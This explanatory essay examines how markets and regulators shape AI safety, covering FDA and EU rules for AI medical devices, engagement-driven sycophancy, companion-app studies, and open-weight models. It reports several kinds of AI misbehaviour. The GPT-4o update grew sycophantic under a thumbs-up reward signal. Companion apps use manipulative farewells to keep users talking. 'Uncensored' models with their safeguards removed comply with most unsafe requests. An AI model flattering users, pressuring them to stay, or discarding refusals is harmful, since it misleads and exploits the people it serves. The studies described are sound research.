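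That claim applies to patients like the ones in the test. Suppose 75 of the 100 had advanced disease, of whom the software found 72, and 25 had early disease, of whom it found 18. Suppose also that a second hospital runs a screening programme, so three quarters of its diseased patients are at the early stage. If the software detects each stage as well as before, it will find 96% of the advanced cases and 72% of the early ones, or 78% overall. This is below the bottom of the interval, although nobody made an error. A different scanner could lower the figure further.

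The test also included no healthy patients, so it didn't measure false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 patients of whom 2,000 are ill, it would flag 1,800 ill people and 800 healthy ones, so 69% of its flags would be right. If only 100 were ill, it would flag 90 ill people and 990 healthy ones, and 8% would be right. Doctors at the second hospital might soon start ignoring the software's flags.

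The second hospital could run its own test, but a hospital that sees 20 cases a year would need five years to collect 100. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that large academic centres examine AI tools closely. Smaller hospitals will often have to rely on the manufacturer's figure.

### Monitoring after sale

American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause them. Such reporting works best for sudden failures. If software gradually gets worse at finding tumours because a hospital has replaced its scanners, doctors may not discover the missed cases for a year or more, and even then may not connect them with the software.

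In September 2025 the FDA asked for ideas on measuring the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices (Malek, 2025). Such measurement is more urgent for generative AI, because nobody can test every question a patient might ask. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). It contains no new requirements, but officials say that formal guidance will follow.

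One idea is to assess a generative device somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. The manufacturer would first run benchmark tests of the device's medical knowledge, safety and communication. It would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for instance by running the software on live cases without showing its answers to the treating staff. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of acceptable evidence, from old patient records to prospective studies.

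The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get useful devices sooner, but some failures would be discovered only after they had affected patients. The trade makes sense only if somebody does the monitoring, and Owens says that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers sent the agency hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

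Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the devices. The groups also want to avoid liability, but their argument has force where hospitals cannot judge a product.

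Little of this pressure reaches the developer of a base model. The FDA has suggested that these developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for the agency to consult when reviewing devices built on them. The filings would help reviewers more than hospitals, and a developer that earns little from medical devices has little reason to file.

### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, and its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority designates to assess devices. The notified body examines the company's quality system and technical documents, including its clinical evaluation.

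The American and European systems can reach different results for the same product. a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that a notified body had certified its software, which detects 182 findings on CT scans and helps draft reports, as a class IIb device. The product has no FDA clearance and is not on sale in the United States. This example does not show that either regulator is stricter in general.

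The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for AI products that need a notified body's certificate under device law, which include most diagnostic software. The Act classes these products as high-risk, so their manufacturers will have to meet rules on training data, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. The same notified body can check both sets of rules. The Act also allows for changes that the manufacturer specified at the start, much as an American change control plan does. The EU has postponed these duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Until then, manufacturers mainly answer to device law, which already requires risk management and monitoring after sale.

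### Health software that needs no evidence

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and published guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to check the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains.

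A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could qualify. The fourth condition is harder for a language model to meet, because its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A busy doctor may also accept a recommendation without reading the reasons given for it.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, along with its guidance on low-risk wellness products, which it generally does not regulate. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size. The exemption does not cover software for patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that existing policies still apply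 to patient-facing software that meets the device definition.

General chatbots mostly escape medical device rules because their developers do not sell them for a medical purpose. A patient who asks an insulin app about a dose gets an answer from regulated software, but the same patient can also ask ChatGPT, whose answer no regulator will have reviewed. MedTech Dive reports that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study said they had used a model for mental health. Yet GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that a study of 1,430 FDA authorisations of AI devices found none under a psychiatry or behavioural health panel, though other panels may have reviewed relevant software.

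Buyers cannot make up for the missing regulator here, because a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain suffers the harm of a wrong answer but usually cannot recognise one. The rules also give companies a reason to keep their claims vague. A developer that advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of diagnoses would have to prove it, while one that let users draw their own conclusions would not. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are building tools that avoid device rules until the FDA explains what it will require, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig."

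The FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health products lets companies ask the agency not to enforce its authorisation requirement while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated how well the pilot's devices work for the uses under study.

### Hospitals and banks compared

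| | Bank validation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The buyer | The manufacturer |
| Who reviews the tests | The bank's own reviewers, and examiners | The FDA or a notified body |
| Who sees the evidence | The bank and its supervisor | The regulator in full, the public in summary |
| What brings a product under the rules | How the bank uses it | What the manufacturer intends and claims |
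| After the supplier changes the product | The bank should test again | The manufacturer follows its change plan or may need a new review |

A bank has little reason to pay for better tests of a base model that its competitors also use. A device manufacturer cannot sell without the required evidence, and it spreads the cost over every hospital that buys. But the manufacturer may be able to avoid device rules by changing what it claims about its product, whereas a bank must still answer its supervisor's questions even if a supplier describes a product as a general assistant.

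Both systems require a device to be fit for a stated use. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that generative AI makes it harder to confine a product to one such use. Doctors may also legally use a cleared device on kinds of patients it hasn't been tested on.

Neither system covers what a base model can do when other people use it. Innolitics notes that UpDoc was reportedly using models from several developers in 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A reviewer of the insulin app needs to know whether it records glucose readings correctly, and has no more reason than a bank to test whether the model would help a stranger write malicious software.

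## Consumers and the reward for engagement

Consumers don't have validation teams like banks do, so they judge a model by their impression of each conversation. Developers collect these impressions in enormous numbers and train on them, which probably lets consumers shape a model's manner more directly than any bank does, even though no subscriber negotiates anything.

### How a preference gets into the model

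Developers refine a model partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers to a prompt and makes higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls these scores reward signals. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. Users show whether they like an answer partly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it in ChatGPT.

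OpenAI also tries each promising update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone, a method known as A/B testing. The company looks at thumbs ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and usage patterns. Tests like this can also measure retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month.

Public leaderboards add outside pressure to please users. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. Model A should beat model B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R is a model's rating. Suppose voters choose a model 55% of the time over an otherwise equal rival because its tone is warmer. The warmer model would then lead by about 35 points, even though its answers are no more accurate. Developers have tuned models for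 this audience. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was adapted for conversation and differed from the one it released to the public.

All of these methods record what a person thought of an answer at the time, or whether the person came back, but not whether the advice was any good a month later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had led the company to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users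 at the time.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. On May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

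An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on thumbs-up, because some users dislike hearing that their business plan is weak. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up signal has weight w, the honest answer's total is 1.0 + 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer has the higher total when w is greater than 0.8.

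| Weight on thumbs-up (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.05 | Honesty |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.32 | Neither |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Flattery |

Suppose the developers set w at 0.7, which is safe. Another team then makes a change that happens to reduce the main reward to three quarters of its former strength. That change is also safe without the thumbs-up signal, since the honest answer would score 0.75 and the flattering one 0.45. But with both changes in place, the honest answer scores 1.03 and the flattering one 1.08. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

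OpenAI's review had several chances to catch the update's sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, and no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction. It later called that decision wrong. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good.

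A correction need not be large. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 on flattering answers would raise the threshold for w from 0.8 to 1.2. It is harder to say whether a developer that depends on consumers gains anything by applying such a penalty when users prefer the flattery.

### What flattery does to the person who receives it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and on descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The paper also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to an earlier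 version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the percentages describe models that developers have largely replaced.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The team had instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as either reasonable or unreasonable. People who talked to the flattering version, which treated their conduct as reasonable, rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

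Cheng and colleagues compared a model that approved with one that disapproved, so some of the gap may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. They did not include a neutral model because people often took neutral answers as mild approval.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without taking sides. Participants with an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day. At the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before but enjoyed it slightly less.

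The flattered group also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. The researchers erased the chat history after every session, but some commercial chatbots remember earlier conversations, so the effect of a real product could be larger or smaller.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI was the choice of 54.6%, who tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. For a developer that has to pick one default personality, a candid one would appeal to fewer people, which makes candour another property with negative willingness to pay. But 45% of people chose one of the other versions, so there is a market for a less flattering assistant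 if users can find one. After the April episode, OpenAI's plans included letting users choose among several default personalities, which would help people who want candour but also let the majority keep the flattery.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of chatbot use and loneliness run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

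People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people might have talked more because their month was going badly, rather than becoming lonelier because of the chatbot. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause of a slight fall in loneliness across the groups.

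The results on voice suggest that engagement is not always harmful. People with the expressive voice spent the most time, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so a developer that maximised time would choose that voice. But for the same amount of time, they were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages shrank among heavy users, particularly those with the neutral voice.

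Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. They found a pattern in the internal activity of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding more or less of this pattern, they could make the model warm and chatty or cold and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

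In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warm versions more helpful, but those versions increased attachment, including sadness when conversations ended and a wish for future AI companionship. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to people's mental or social health.

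A one-day A/B test would overstate how much people like a warm model, so OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should remove part of the bias. A retention test might not, because people in the study wanted the model more over time while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

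The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. It surveyed 1,182 users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would give, and 63% of the original group did not return, although the researchers adjusted statistically for the dropouts.

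### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which signals to the app that it is about to lose their attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12–23% of the conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest ones.

The researchers tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained emotional manipulation. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish made by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user,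 hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

To measure the effect, the researchers built their own companion. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
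|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one exchange from an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

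People who stayed did so mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in three quarters the user again said they wanted to leave. Many replied out of politeness. A company that measures success by message count would count even an angry reply to a chatbot that pressed the user to stay.

The audit cannot show that the companies designed these replies. A model that has learned from fiction to play a jealous lover might produce them unprompted. If the companies had tuned their apps carefully, they would probably have relied on the hint, the most effective tactic, but it appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies. A company could still end up with more manipulative replies, without designing them, by keeping whichever version of its companion retains users best.

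### Whether users punish a product they distrust

Consumers can leave a chatbot more easily than a bank can leave a supplier. If they abandon products that manipulate them, the market should correct the problem without regulation. OpenAI's reversal within four days supports this argument, since user complaints helped prompt it. Companion apps that cling to users also risk losing them. Claims to need the user and threats of restraint raised the intention to quit from 46 to 70 or more, and made people much more willing to warn others about the app.

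But readers who saw the hint, the tactic that held people longest, were no more likely to say they would quit than those who saw a neutral goodbye, even though they rated it as more manipulative. In Klein and Leffler's account, reputation works when buyers discover bad quality and take their money elsewhere. Here some buyers apparently discovered the bad quality but didn't mind it enough to leave.

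Evidence from actual behaviour is scarcer and ambiguous. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether. The method does not show why they stopped, and a user who leaves out of boredom gives the developer no reason to become more honest. De Freitas and colleagues report that companion apps lose many customers in the long run. Those losses could reflect distrust, but they also give developers a motive to hold on to the customers they have.

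Some users have demanded the return of products that critics worried about. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users described feelings like grief. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. A developer that makes its assistant less ingratiating can therefore expect to lose some of its most devoted customers, while users who would have preferred candour may never learn of the change.

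### Subscriptions and advertising

How a developer charges affects which kind of engagement it wants. Advertisers pay for attention, so an ad-funded app earns more from every extra hour of use. A subscriber pays the same however long the conversations last, and each answer costs the developer money to produce. On that reasoning, subscriptions should remove the incentive to prolong conversations.

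That reasoning leaves out renewal. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses the chatbot for 10 hours, which costs the developer 50 cents an hour. The developer keeps $15 a month. If 10% of such subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for ten months and earns the developer $150. Suppose a clingier version doubles use to 20 hours, which cuts the monthly profit to $10, but only 6% cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for nearly 17 months, and the total profit rises to $167. If 8% canceled each month, the total would be only $125, less than with the original version. These numbers are invented, but they show that a subscription rewards attachment rather than time spent. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew while enjoyment faded.

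An advertising business that has the same costs and earns 80 cents an hour gains $3 from the extra 10 hours, whether or not the user is attached. It also has a motive that a subscription business lacks, because advertisers would value influence over what the assistant recommends.

Of the five companion apps that produced manipulative farewells, the three with advertisements had a manipulative reply rate of 43%, compared with 29% for the two without. But Chai, which carried advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five at 13.5%, and all five also sold premium features. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from other differences between them.

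Companies that run general chatbots now face the same choice. When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18. Users can check whether a child's account shows advertisements, but not what the company optimises for. Anthropic, which reports no advertising revenue, has less reason to want long conversations, though it still needs its subscribers to renew.

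### Parents, courts and regulators

The strongest pressure against engagement has come from people other than the users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information, and that OpenAI designed the product to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. On the day of the lawsuit, the company also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so longer use can itself increase the risk.

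OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Parents can link a teenager's account to their own, block ChatGPT during set hours, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI, which also faced lawsuits from parents, went further and in November 2025 stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It gave up part of its audience to make this change, which neither its young users nor its advertisers had asked for. Lawsuits make the developer bear some of the harm, which did not happen in the earlier example of the misuse safeguard.

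The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children and how they enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. It also asked for internal tests, which could show outsiders what the companies know about their products' effects.

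California later passed SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must make clear that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexual content and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

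The law deals with sudden harms better than slow ones. An earlier draft would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to encourage engagement, but legislators removed the provision. The notice that the companion is an AI may not help much against flattery either. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, readers who believed an AI had written a flattering reply trusted it less than readers who believed a person had, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

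Protections for minors also require a company to know who is a minor. People can lie about their birthday, so in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating age from how an account is used. If 500 of every 10,000 users are minors, a system that identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults would restrict 450 minors and 475 adults, so more than half of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. If the developer loosened the system to avoid annoying adults, so that it misclassified only 1% of them, it might identify just 60% of the minors and miss 200 instead of 50. A developer can let adults prove their age, but they would have to hand over a document or a photograph. The system thus inconveniences adult subscribers to protect other people's children, and a developer acting only on sales would tend to loosen it.

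### Which harms users notice

Users noticed the April 2025 update because the flattery was crude and reached almost everyone in the same week, so they could compare it with the model they had used a few days earlier. They also notice a companion chatbot that begs them to stay. In both cases the harm is quick and unpleasant, and the user knows what caused it. Developers have good commercial reasons to remove such behaviour, so outside work on it will probably change little. A user in crisis may be the least likely to complain, but a death or an injury can bring pressure from parents, journalists and lawyers.

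Bad advice is much harder to spot when it agrees with the user. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the flattering model as objective, fair and honest. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may lose the friend and never blame the chatbot.

Slow dependence is even harder to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a drop in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 16/0.2², or 400, people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. A single user has no comparison group, and cannot tell whether a slightly less enjoyable month with friends was due to the chatbot or something else. The user bears nearly all of this harm, so b is close to 1, but can hardly detect it, so o is close to zero. Most people also prefer the assistant that does the harm.

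A developer with hundreds of millions of users could easily detect such an effect by giving some of them a less flattering version for six months and asking both groups about their lives. Retention data alone would not reveal it, because dependent users and satisfied users both keep coming back.

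## What users of open-weight models ask for

The developer of an open-weight model cannot run A/B tests like OpenAI's because it does not see who uses the model, what they use it for, or how they have changed it.

### A product the developer gives away

Developers usually earn nothing when someone downloads their model. Some, such as China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, sell access to the same model on their own servers, but a rival hosting company can often download it and offer it at a lower price. Others profit indirectly. Nvidia, for example, publishes open-weight models and sells the chips people run them on.

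The developer therefore has little reason to add a safety property, even one that users want for themselves. In the earlier example, the audit logs were worth 72. A developer that collected 2% of that would earn 1.44, so it would not build them.

The developer cannot recall a flawed open-weight model either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but it had no way to take back copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

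### Firms, researchers and hobbyists

Some firms choose open weights to keep data on their own machines. An insurer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need a zero-retention agreement with the developer, because the developer never receives its claimants' files. However, the insurer has to supply the hardware, security and staff itself.

Such a firm also avoids vendor lock-in, the cost of leaving a supplier it depends on. GitHub's customers lost Claude Fable 5 three days after getting it, but nobody can withdraw a model a company already holds. A bank that has run 300 clean tests can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes.

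Firms also want a licence that plainly allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. This preference can work against safety, because a company's lawyers have to interpret any clause that forbids harmful uses.

Researchers want to inspect and change the model. Kirk and colleagues could adjust how warmly a chatbot behaved because the weights of Llama 3.1 are public. Researchers also need legal permission. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers hinder good-faith safety testing with legal terms or technical obstacles.

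Hobbyists mostly want a model that is free and fits on a home computer. Many of them write fiction or play games with it, and some want a model that never refuses.

### What OpenRouter's figures show

The largest public dataset on these users comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of weekly traffic over the year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

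Role-play, which includes interactive stories, games and adult conversation, accounted for about 52% of open-weight tokens. Programming came second at 15–20%. Programming requests are typically three to four times as long as general ones, so role-play would probably lead by even more if the study had counted requests instead of tokens.

Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late autumn. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play users partly because they are less constrained by content filters. This is plausible, since a refusal in the middle of a story spoils it, but the data don't show why users choose a model. Lower prices could also explain the shift.

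The study comes from companies with a financial interest in its subject. OpenRouter profits when customers use many different models, and Andreessen Horowitz, whose staff co-wrote the study, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The study's categories are less reliable than its totals because they come from an automated classifier that read only the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. This sample began in May 2025 and included only customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

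These figures exclude hospitals that run a model on their own servers, and a company that cares about confidentiality is unlikely to accept the discount. The study is therefore most likely to miss the firms that choose open weights for privacy. Role-play's 52% share covers only one marketplace, and its share of all open-weight use could be much lower.

### Users who want no refusals

OpenRouter data also reveal little about people who want a model without refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one modified, "uncensored" model among the 529 that OpenRouter offered in October 2025. Most people who use uncensored models download them.

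Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards and found 8,608 model repositories. Sokhansanj then gave 20 of these models and five unmodified ones 50 unsafe requests, covering matters such as fraud, disinformation and criminal instructions. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

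The gap is large enough to hold despite the study's small sample and its counting of partial answers as compliance. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. But the test didn't measure the quality of the answers to dangerous questions.

Five of the 1,303 accounts that published these models drew 60.6% of the downloads. The study's abstract gives this as the share for the top 5% of providers, but 5% would be 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone drew 85.8%, so the figure must refer to five accounts.

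Two later counts suggest that the supply has grown. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, counts one common type of modification. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts several types and separates original models from repackaged copies.

| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
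| Sokhansanj | Repositories that appeared to have weakened safeguards, up to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| WYSU | Models with one common type of modification, 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| 10a Labs | Repositories linked to the removal of safeguards, January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360, including 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies |

These numbers measure supply better than demand. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original models a month until simpler software appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of users need not rise in proportion to the number of models. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's count had a total of about 43 million downloads, not much more than the 38 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular ordinary model. Download counts are also imprecise, because one person who downloads a model to three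 machines counts three times.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend these models. It classified 37% as general chatbots and 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes. An AI classifier sorted the applications without human checks, and the figures don't show how many people use each one.

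Users who want models that don't refuse requests have some legitimate reasons. The head of an AI security company told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and another researcher said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of a tool for removing refusals objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say. NPR also reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives.

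Developers of open-weight models lose little by including refusals, because a security team that finds them annoying can download a copy someone else has modified to remove them instead of switching to another supplier. This also means that refusals don't stop anyone determined to avoid them. Deleting the modified models doesn't help much either. 10a Labs found that other accounts repackage each original modified model an average of 2.4 times, so copies remain after a platform removes the first one.

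### Filters that a deployer adds

Many deployers want more protection than the model provides. A shop that puts an open-weight chatbot on its website does not want it to insult customers or explain how to pick locks. The shop can add a filter model, a second, usually smaller model that reads each message and draft answer and flags any that fall into a forbidden category. Casper and colleagues list several that developers have published alongside their main models, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard.

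Such a filter mostly prevents harm to the shop itself, and the shop can test it on its own customers' messages before relying on it. So b and o are both high, and deployers would probably get these filters without help from outside researchers. But a criminal has no reason to install one, so they do almost nothing to protect a criminal's victims.

### Why developers test models they give away

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained versions of the larger model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. The company assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

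OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model's risk to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not. Wallace and colleagues found that the specially trained model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High.

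OpenAI's second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly extend what open models could already do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model did as well as OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss, or nearly as well. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, OpenAI's version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The real gap is probably smaller, because OpenAI did not train its rivals' models in the same way. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

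The second question is reasonable for a single release but works less well as a general rule. If ten developers in turn each release a model 4 points better than the last, open models gain 40 points, even though no single release looked like a large step.

No customer paid for these tests. OpenAI had its own risk framework to follow, and a disaster involving gpt-oss would have hurt the brand it uses to sell its other products. Modified copies often keep the original model's name, which makes the original developer easier to identify. A company without a large paid business would lose less from such a disaster.

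Other developers report much less. Casper and colleagues examined the documents of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each developer. Only the gpt-oss documents reported tests of what a malicious user could turn the model into. Six documents mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in three sentences or fewer, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Developers may have done work they did not report.

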